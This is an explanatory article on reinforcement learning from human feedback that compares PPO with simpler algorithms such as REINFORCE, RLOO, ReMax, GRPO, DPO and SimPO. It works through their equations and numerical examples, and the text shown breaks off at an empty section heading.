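# Simplicity in RLHF: are cheaper, easier-to-tune algorithms as good as PPO?

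## What RLHF does and why its standard algorithm was called too complicated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher predicted ratings. The usual algorithm for that last step has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO needs several large models at the same time and has many settings to tune. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several simpler algorithms and argued that they need less computing power and tuning and work at least as well.

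### The three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version of the pipeline that later researchers treat as the template. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, still describe the same three stages as the standard framework.

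The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and the developer trains the pretrained model to imitate them, producing the SFT model. Demonstrations of this quality are expensive, and as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

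The next stage makes use of that. The model generates several completions (a completion is one full response to a prompt) and human labelers rank them. For InstructGPT the labelers ranked between four and nine completions per prompt, on roughly 33,000 prompts. The developer then trains a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training minimises this loss:

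$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the completion the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $D$ the dataset of such comparisons. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives completion $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If two completions have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; if one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative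 to other scores for the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model in training is now called the policy, and the developer adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with completion $y$. $\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of prompts without human labels. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over completions has moved from the reference model's. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence,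 where $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence counts.

The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so the penalty can go straight into the reward for each completion:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a completion, the penalty for that completion is $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI project that InstructGPT built on, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps completions close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge. The second reason matters because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments. When the OpenAI team pushed optimisation far enough, the reward model's scores kept rising while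 people liked the summaries less.

That formula is short, and most of the simpler algorithms aim at the same target. The dispute is over the machinery for reaching it.

### One PPO training step

RLHF uses reinforcement learning because a language model writes by sampling discrete tokens (words or fragments of words) one after another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this makes the objective non-differentiable, so a developer cannot simply pass the gradient of the score back through the sampled text. Reinforcement learning instead scores completions written by the policy, then makes the tokens of good completions more likely and those of bad completions less likely. The hard part is deciding how much credit each token deserves.

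PPO treats each token as a separate action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state. According to *Lecture 3* of Lambert's course on RLHF, a training step begins with the current policy writing completions for a fresh batch of prompts. Methods that learn from the policy's own new completions are called online, while those that learn from a fixed dataset are called offline.

The reward model then gives each finished completion one score, which is assigned to the last token. Every token, including the last, also receives its own KL penalty, $\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)]$, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the text before it. A 200-token answer therefore receives 200 small penalties but only one score from the reward model.

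To spread that verdict over the tokens PPO uses a critic, also called a value model: a second trained network whose output $V(s_t)$ predicts the reward still to come from a partial completion. The useful quantity is the advantage, meaning how much better a token did than the critic expected. The simplest estimate looks one token ahead,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with $r_t$ the reward at token $t$. If the critic's forecast goes up after a token, the token gets credit. This is bootstrapping: a prediction takes the place of reward that nobody has yet observed. Bootstrapping gives estimates with little noise, but if the critic is wrong, the estimates are wrong in a systematic way. The alternative is to wait for the real outcome and subtract the critic's forecast from it. That estimate is right on average however bad the critic is, but noisy, because everything that happened after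 token $t$ gets mixed into the verdict on token $t$.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blends the two through a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The general formula also discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, which RLHF normally sets to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-token estimate remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the observed outcome minus $V(s_t)$.

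The choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether PPO raises or lowers a token's probability. Suppose a three-token completion earns a final reward of 1, ignore the KL charges, and let the critic's forecasts before the three tokens be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The one-token estimates are then 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 0$, PPO lowers the second token's probability because the critic's forecast fell after it. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and PPO raises the same token's probability because the completion turned out well. At 0.95, which Lambert gives as a typical default for language models, the second token's advantage is 0.37. Which update is right depends on whether the drop in the critic's forecast was justified. Schulman and colleagues warned in 2015 that bias is more dangerous than noise, because more samples average out noise but don't correct a systematic error.

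Then comes the update. Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, typically two to four by Lambert's account. After the first of them the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the completions, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it stood at generation time. It maximises the average over tokens of

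$$\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.1 or 0.2. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it, its gradient drops to zero once its probability reaches 0.12. For a token with a negative advantage and the same starting probability, the gradient drops to zero at 0.08. Clipping never blocks a correction, so a token with a positive advantage keeps its gradient if it has become less likely during the update. The critic trains on the same batch by minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards actually received. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

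Clipping and the KL penalty both restrict how the policy changes. Clipping limits how far it moves on one batch from the policy that generated that batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the SFT model over the whole run.

The loop uses four models:

| Model | What it does | Trained during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the completions | Yes |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come at each token | Yes |
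| Reward model | Scores finished completions | No, frozen |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No, frozen |

The old policy doesn't require a fifth model, because a program only has to store the token probabilities from generation time. The four models can differ in size. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a policy, critic and reward model of the same size, and gave the critic separate parameters so that its early updates would not damage the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, with policies of up to 175 billion parameters. They wanted to save compute, and had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic.

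### How an algorithm for robots and games became the default

PPO came out of research on reinforcement learning, not language. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, learn very slowly when they update the policy in small steps, and one large step can ruin it. An earlier remedy, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), put a hard limit on each update, but the procedure was fairly complicated. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) sought comparable reliability by changing a few lines of code. They tested PPO on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. In the robot experiments that compared versions of the objective, the policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which learned entirely by trial and error.

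OpenAI made PPO its in-house default in 2017, citing "its ease of use and good performance", and said it was much easier to implement and tune than competing algorithms. Seven years later, critics said PPO was hard to implement and tune.

RLHF began without PPO. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They then trained on the learned reward, using TRPO for the robots and an older actor-critic method for the games. PPO was introduced when RLHF was applied to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a learned reward and a KL penalty. They used an existing PPO implementation and kept most of its default settings. The 2020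 summarisation project scaled the method up to 6.7 billion parameters, where the reinforcement-learning stage alone took about 320 GPU-days. Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to general instructions, explicitly citing both earlier projects.

The three language projects seem to have inherited PPO more than argued for it. All three came out of OpenAI, where PPO was already the default, and they shared authors with the 2017 PPO paper. Alec Radford was also an author of the GPT-2 work, and John Schulman of InstructGPT. PPO's standing in RLHF therefore rested at first much more on the fact that it worked than on comparisons with simpler algorithms on language tasks, though this is no evidence that it was the wrong choice.

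Early on, Ouyang and colleagues described their training environment as a bandit, a problem with one decision and one reward. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Yet PPO, with its critic and GAE, treats the response as a long sequence of decisions that must each be valued separately.

### The argument for simplicity

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI company Cohere, built their case on that mismatch, with simplicity as their "guiding principle". They objected that PPO typically has to load up to four models at once, each of which may have billions of parameters, and that it is so unstable and intricate that tuning it well takes specialist knowledge. They then asked whether developers could avoid both problems "while preserving performance".

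They expect simpler algorithms to do as well because PPO guards against problems that RLHF mostly lacks. A simulated robot starts with random behaviour, so its gradient estimates are very noisy and a single update can ruin the policy. A language model enters RLHF after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at most positions it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. It also gets no real reward until the completion ends. If they are right, RLHF has little need for PPO's critic, which estimates the value of unfinished completions, or its clipping, which limits large updates.

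The argument bundles together three claims, and each could be true without the others.

Lower resource use is the easiest to check, since much of it can be measured by counting models in memory, tokens generated, and hours of GPU time. The counting still needs care, because an algorithm that drops the critic saves memory but may compensate by generating several completions for every prompt, which takes more time.

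Whether simpler algorithms need less tuning is harder to establish. PPO plainly has more hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$. But an algorithm with few hyperparameters can still be sensitive to their values. The tuning burden is the number of runs, the compute and the expertise needed to find values that work, and published complaints about PPO's complexity do not measure it directly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 details that mattered in reproducing OpenAI's summarisation work. Some of them concern PPO itself. For example, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be disabled, or the ratio $\rho_t$ will differ from 1 before the policy has changed. Many others deal with trimming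 long prompts, padding text to equal length or setting up the reward model, and a developer who switched to another online algorithm would still face those.

The claim that simpler algorithms lose no performance matters most and is the most open to dispute, partly because "performance" has several meanings. An algorithm can be better at raising the reward model's score without training a model whose answers people prefer. Researchers therefore also report win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge (a person or another language model) prefers one model's completion to another's. On mathematics and code, they can check whether the answer is correct. The weaker form of the claim is that simpler algorithms match PPO, but Ahmadian and colleagues argue that they beat it.

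In practice, an algorithm's performance is hard to separate from how difficult it is to tune. If PPO loses a comparison, it may be the worse algorithm, or the experimenters may not have found good settings for it. A defender of PPO will call the second case an unfair test. A practitioner without a specialist on the team could fairly reply that this result is to be expected if PPO is hard to tune. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that PPO is hard to tune without settling whether it performs worse when tuned well.

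### Dropping reinforcement learning, or keeping it and dropping PPO's extras

Researchers who wanted something simpler went in two directions. Rafailov and colleagues, who called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure", removed reinforcement learning altogether and replaced the last two stages with one, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective but reformulates it so that the policy itself serves as the reward model. Training becomes an offline classification task on a fixed set of human comparisons, with no need to generate text. DPO keeps the policy and the reference model but needs no critic or separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues claimed that it was light on compute, needed little tuning and performed as well as or better than existing methods, much the same three claims that the Cohere group would make a year later. Huang and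 colleagues attribute the appeal of such methods to PPO's need to hold three or four models in GPU memory and to generate and score new completions throughout training.

Ahmadian and colleagues objected that researchers developing "RL-free" methods had abandoned reinforcement learning entirely without considering whether a simpler form of it would do. They proposed REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an extension that compares several completions of the same prompt. Both keep the online loop, the reward model and the KL penalty, but they drop the critic, GAE and clipping, and treat the whole completion as a single action. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, also drops the critic but keeps PPO's clipping.

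The two programmes can therefore fail for different reasons. DPO doesn't collect fresh data during training, so its results depend on how well a fixed set of comparisons covers what the policy will write. REINFORCE and RLOO do use fresh completions, but they learn from one score per completion instead of assigning credit to each token, and that score may not be enough. If PPO beats DPO on some task, RLOO may still match PPO there, because PPO's advantage may come from the online data that RLOO also uses.

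## The simpler algorithms and what each one removes

The simpler online algorithms, like PPO, train on scored completions from the policy. They move its parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction that most quickly makes completion $y_i$ more likely, and $w_i$ is a weight. A positive weight raises the completion's probability and a negative weight lowers it. PPO uses its critic to give each token its own weight. REINFORCE, RLOO, ReMax, GRPO and best-of-n fine-tuning normally calculate one weight per completion from the scores alone and apply it to every token. DPO and SimPO train offline on pairs of completions, without scores.

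To illustrate each algorithm, suppose the policy writes four completions to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Training has just begun, so the policy still matches the reference model and the KL penalty is zero.

### REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline

The developer wants the gradient of the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)$. Nobody can compute that sum, because it runs over every text the policy could write. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

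$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own completions, and a developer can estimate an average by sampling. The reward enters only as a number, so it doesn't matter that nobody can differentiate through the sampled text. (The KL penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.)

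Used like this, the reward is a poor weight. All four scores in the example are positive, so the update pushes up whichever completion the policy happens to draw, including the two bad ones. Over many draws the good completions get pushed harder and win out, but single updates are very noisy. REINFORCE therefore subtracts a baseline $b$:

$$w = R(x,y) - b$$

The average gradient stays the same as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled completion. Ahmadian and colleagues set $b$ to the mean of the rewards seen so far in training, which takes almost no compute and needs no tuning.

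*REINFORCE*, Wolfe's guide for practitioners, sets out the procedure. The policy generates one completion per prompt, and the program stores the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reward model scores each completion. The program then subtracts the average reward from each score, multiplies the result by the completion's summed log-probabilities, and averages over the batch to get the update. The algorithm's name is an acronym for this formula, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

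With no critic, GAE, clipping or repeated updates on a batch, the main settings left are the policy's learning rate and $\beta$.

REINFORCE also drops PPO's attempt to distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a completion. It treats the completion as a single action, and because the completion's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, every token gets the same weight. If one false sentence spoils an otherwise good answer, REINFORCE lowers the probability of the whole answer. It can learn which sentence caused the problem only from other completions that leave that sentence out.

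The moving average, however, ignores the prompt. If the average reward over all prompts so far is 0.8, the four completions get weights of 0.2, −0.6, −0.2 and −0.6, and REINFORCE pushes down the third one even though it is better than the policy's typical answer to this prompt. This is a problem with reward models because the Bradley–Terry loss only makes scores comparable within a prompt. When Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B in *ReMax*, they saw rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 within one small batch, and the spread was still wide after a full pass through the data. They note that rewards for an open-ended request, such as a short story about a best friend, are distributed quite differently from rewards for a factual question about a capital city.

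### RLOO

REINFORCE leave-one-out solves this by generating $k$ completions for each prompt. The baseline for each one is the mean reward of the others:

$$w_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

In the example, the other three completions average 0.33, so the first gets an advantage of 1.0 − 0.33 = 0.67. The others get −0.40, 0.13 and −0.40. The third completion now has a small positive weight, as it should. On a hard prompt, all the rewards are low, so the baseline is low too. A critic would also adjust for difficulty, but it would have to learn to, whereas RLOO recalculates its baseline at every step.

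Leaving out the completion's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the completion it judges. In practice this makes only a difference of scale. If $\bar R$ is the mean of all $k$ rewards, a little algebra gives

$$w_i = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R(x,y_i)-\bar R\big)$$

The example's mean is 0.5, the deviations from it are 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.3, and multiplying them by 4/3 gives the RLOO advantages.

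With two completions the algorithm becomes especially simple. The advantages are $R_1 - R_2$ and $R_2 - R_1$, and averaging the two gradient terms gives

$$\frac{R_1-R_2}{2}\;\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

This is the gradient that a developer would get from minimising the loss

$$-\,\frac{R_1-R_2}{2}\;\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}$$

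with the rewards held fixed. It is a contrastive loss: it makes the better completion more likely relative to the worse one, and the size of the push depends on the reward gap. If the policy had written only the first two completions, the gap would be 0.8. With the first and third it would be 0.4, and the push would be half as strong. With the second and fourth there would be no update, because they scored the same. Larger groups work the same way. RLOO with four completions is an average over the six possible pairs, each weighted by its gap.

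RLOO drops the same parts of PPO as REINFORCE does, and adds one setting, $k$. Ahmadian and colleagues used two and four.

### ReMax

Li and colleagues solved the same problem with a single extra completion. For each prompt the policy writes one completion by sampling in the usual way and another greedily, always taking the most probable next token. The greedy completion's reward is the baseline:

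$$w = R(x,y) - R(x,y^{\text{greedy}})$$

ReMax therefore compares each sampled completion with the policy's default answer, its greedy completion. If the greedy completion in the example scored 0.6, the four samples would get weights of 0.4, −0.4, 0 and −0.4, though ReMax would normally draw only one of them. The baseline adapts to the prompt, and it also adapts to the stage of training because the default answer improves as the policy does.

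The method relies on generating a whole extra episode quickly. This is usually possible with language models, where an episode is one answer to a prompt, but often not with robots or games such as StarCraft. The method uses the greedy completion only as a baseline, and the policy doesn't train on it. Ahmadian and colleagues preferred RLOO for this reason, since it uses each completion both as training data and as part of the baseline for the others.

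ReMax has about as few settings as an online method can have. Li and colleagues count four PPO hyperparameters that it removes (the clipping range, $\lambda$, the critic's learning rate and the number of updates per batch), and it has no group size to choose. They say its core takes six lines of code, compared with more than 30 for PPO. But its greedy baseline does not always reduce gradient noise. In a simplified problem with two possible answers, they prove that the baseline helps as long as the better answer has a probability of at most one half, but it can make the gradient noisier once that answer dominates. They argue that slow progress at that stage may be useful, because further optimisation tends to overfit the reward model.

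### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which Shao, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They objected to PPO's critic because it is typically about as large as the policy, and because it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

GRPO generates $G$ completions per prompt and standardises their rewards:

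$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The standard deviation of the four example scores is 0.33 (the population version, which divides by four), so the advantages are 1.51, −0.90, 0.30 and −0.90. Every token in a completion gets the same advantage, and the rest of the objective is close to PPO's:

$$J_{i,t}=\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

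Here $J_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in completion $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for that token. GRPO adds up the contributions within each completion, multiplies the sum by $1/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the completion's number of tokens, and averages the results over the $G$ completions.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the objective itself, which keeps the advantages simple. Otherwise the division by the standard deviation would rescale the penalty by a different amount for each prompt. The penalty for a token is

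$$D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if the policy has doubled the token's probability and 0.31 if the policy has halved it. PPO's log-ratio, by contrast, is negative for a token that has become less likely.

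For the *DeepSeekMath* run, Shao and colleagues generated 64 completions per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and the learning rate to $10^{-6}$, and made only one update on each batch. At that update, the policy being trained was still the one that had generated the completions, so every ratio equaled 1 and the clipping in GRPO's formula had no effect in training this first GRPO model.

DeepSeekMath also tests a version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores each step of a solution. This version standardises the scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. This restores some of the finer credit assignment that the critic was meant to provide, but the developer needs a reward model that can judge unfinished solutions.

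### GRPO without the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between completions. If the four scores had been 0.60, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.52, so that the gaps were a tenth as large, RLOO's advantages would also shrink to a tenth, but GRPO's would still be 1.51, −0.90, 0.30 and −0.90. With only two completions, GRPO's advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so the algorithm learns only which completion was better.

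Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. On mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all the completions succeed or nearly all fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of a group that splits seven to one. Its standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by that triples the deviations from the mean. In an evenly split group, GRPO only doubles them. GRPO therefore gives the most emphasis to prompts with the most lopsided results, unless all the rewards in a group are identical. In that case the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

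*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the effect exactly for large groups, where GRPO increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, the policy's chance of solving a problem. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when $p = 0.5$ and about 10 when $p = 0.01$. Whether this extra weight on rare successes is a flaw is debatable, since a developer might want to emphasise hard problems. Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend with a reward model. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that when rewards vary continuously, the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude, so the division can amplify differences that mean very little.

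Liu, Chen and colleagues found another bias in the factor $1/|y_i|$, which averages over the tokens of each completion. Suppose one of the two completions that scored 0.2 has 100 tokens and the other has 300. Both have an advantage of −0.90, but each token of the longer one gets a third of the weight. Training therefore discourages bad answers less when they are long. The team found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

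Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantages in the example become 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.3. RLOO's are the same numbers multiplied by 4/3, as Lambert also notes, so the remaining difference between the two algorithms is clipping. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists the KL penalty as another thing Dr. GRPO removes. Liu, Chen and colleagues left it out because their reward was an automatic check of the answer, which has no training data for the policy's outputs to move away from. A developer using a reward model would have reason to put the penalty back.

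In a comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completions under standard GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited that growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which reports experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4% after 80 steps, while the standard run reached 52.6%. That gap is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same algorithm, and 80 steps is too few for small biases to build up.

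### Best-of-n fine-tuning

The simplest use of a reward model is as a filter. The policy writes several completions, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on it as though a person had written it. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, repeats this in rounds. For each prompt it minimises

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

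In the example, RAFT trains on the first completion and discards the other three, so the weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0. It uses no critic, GAE, clipping or baseline, and its loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss.

RAFT also discards the bad completions. RLOO directly makes the two answers that scored 0.2 less likely, whereas RAFT lowers their probability only by raising that of the best completion. RAFT also ignores how far the best completion scored above the others. The first completion would have had the same weight if it had scored 0.61, or if all four had been poor and it was the least bad. Because RAFT trains only on the top-ranked completion, a reward model error that swaps first and second place changes the entire training example, while in RLOO it only shifts some weights.

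The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) starts from this kind of filtering and reaches REINFORCE in two steps. Filtering gives every surviving completion a weight of one, so the first step is to keep all the completions and weight them by quality, with negative weights for the bad ones. The second step is to generate new completions after every update or every few updates, so that the policy does not overfit to one batch.

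With RAFT, a developer still has to choose the number of completions per prompt, the learning rate, and the amount of training in each round. They can rank completions by the raw reward or by the reward minus the KL penalty, and $\beta$ matters only in the second case.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization begins with the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

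$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

It takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. To see why this is optimal, rewrite the objective as

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

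If the four completions in the example were the only possible ones, and the reference model gave each a probability of 0.25, the best policy with $\beta = 0.5$ would give them probabilities of 0.54, 0.11, 0.24 and 0.11. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would give the first completion a probability of 0.98.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible completion. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

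$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratios of the first two completions differ by 1.6, and half of that is 0.8, exactly the gap between their scores. So the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward model's scores in the reward model's loss. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives

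$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\Delta(y)$ is the log of how many times as likely the policy is as the reference model to write completion $y$.

Each training step takes a batch of recorded comparisons, computes the log-probabilities of both completions in each under the policy and the reference model, and updates the policy by gradient descent on this loss. The developer chooses $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

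The link with RLOO becomes clear once the loss is differentiated. Writing $m$ for the expression inside $\sigma$, each DPO update moves the policy along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

DPO updates the policy in the same direction as RLOO with two completions, but weights the update differently. RLOO's weight is half the reward gap. DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has already separated the pair, and at the start of training it is $\beta/2$ for every pair. In the example, DPO uses only the fact that the first completion beat the second, or that the third beat the second, so it initially pushes equally hard in both cases even though one reward gap is twice the other.

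DPO can still learn about the gap from repeated comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the first completion to the second 69% of the time and the third to the second 60%. With enough comparisons of similar completions, contrary votes would limit the smaller preference more. But a typical dataset contains one vote per pair, and the loss on an isolated pair keeps falling as long as the policy widens the gap between the two completions.

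Li and colleagues stress that DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the goal is the KL-penalised objective. An online method such as ReMax needs neither assumption, and it can train against any reward model, including someone else's, and on prompts without preference data.

### SimPO

DPO still needs the reference model's probabilities. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without them by using the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives the loss as

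$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big),\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in completion $y$ and $a(y)$ is its average log-probability per token.

Dividing by length stops a long completion from getting a lower reward merely because it has more tokens. The new setting $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the preferred completion's reward should exceed the other's. Without a reference model, nothing in the loss ties the policy to its starting point, so how far it moves depends on $\gamma$, $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training. Here $\beta$ also has a different meaning, because it multiplies an average over tokens rather than a log-ratio for the whole completion.

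Reusing DPO's settings for SimPO is therefore risky. Li compared the algorithms with $\beta = 0.1$ throughout and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. At those values, the policy reaches the margin only when the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the preferred completion than for the rejected one, which makes a typical token about 150 times as probable. SimPO came last among the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but a different $\beta$ might have changed the result at the smaller size.

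### What is left to set

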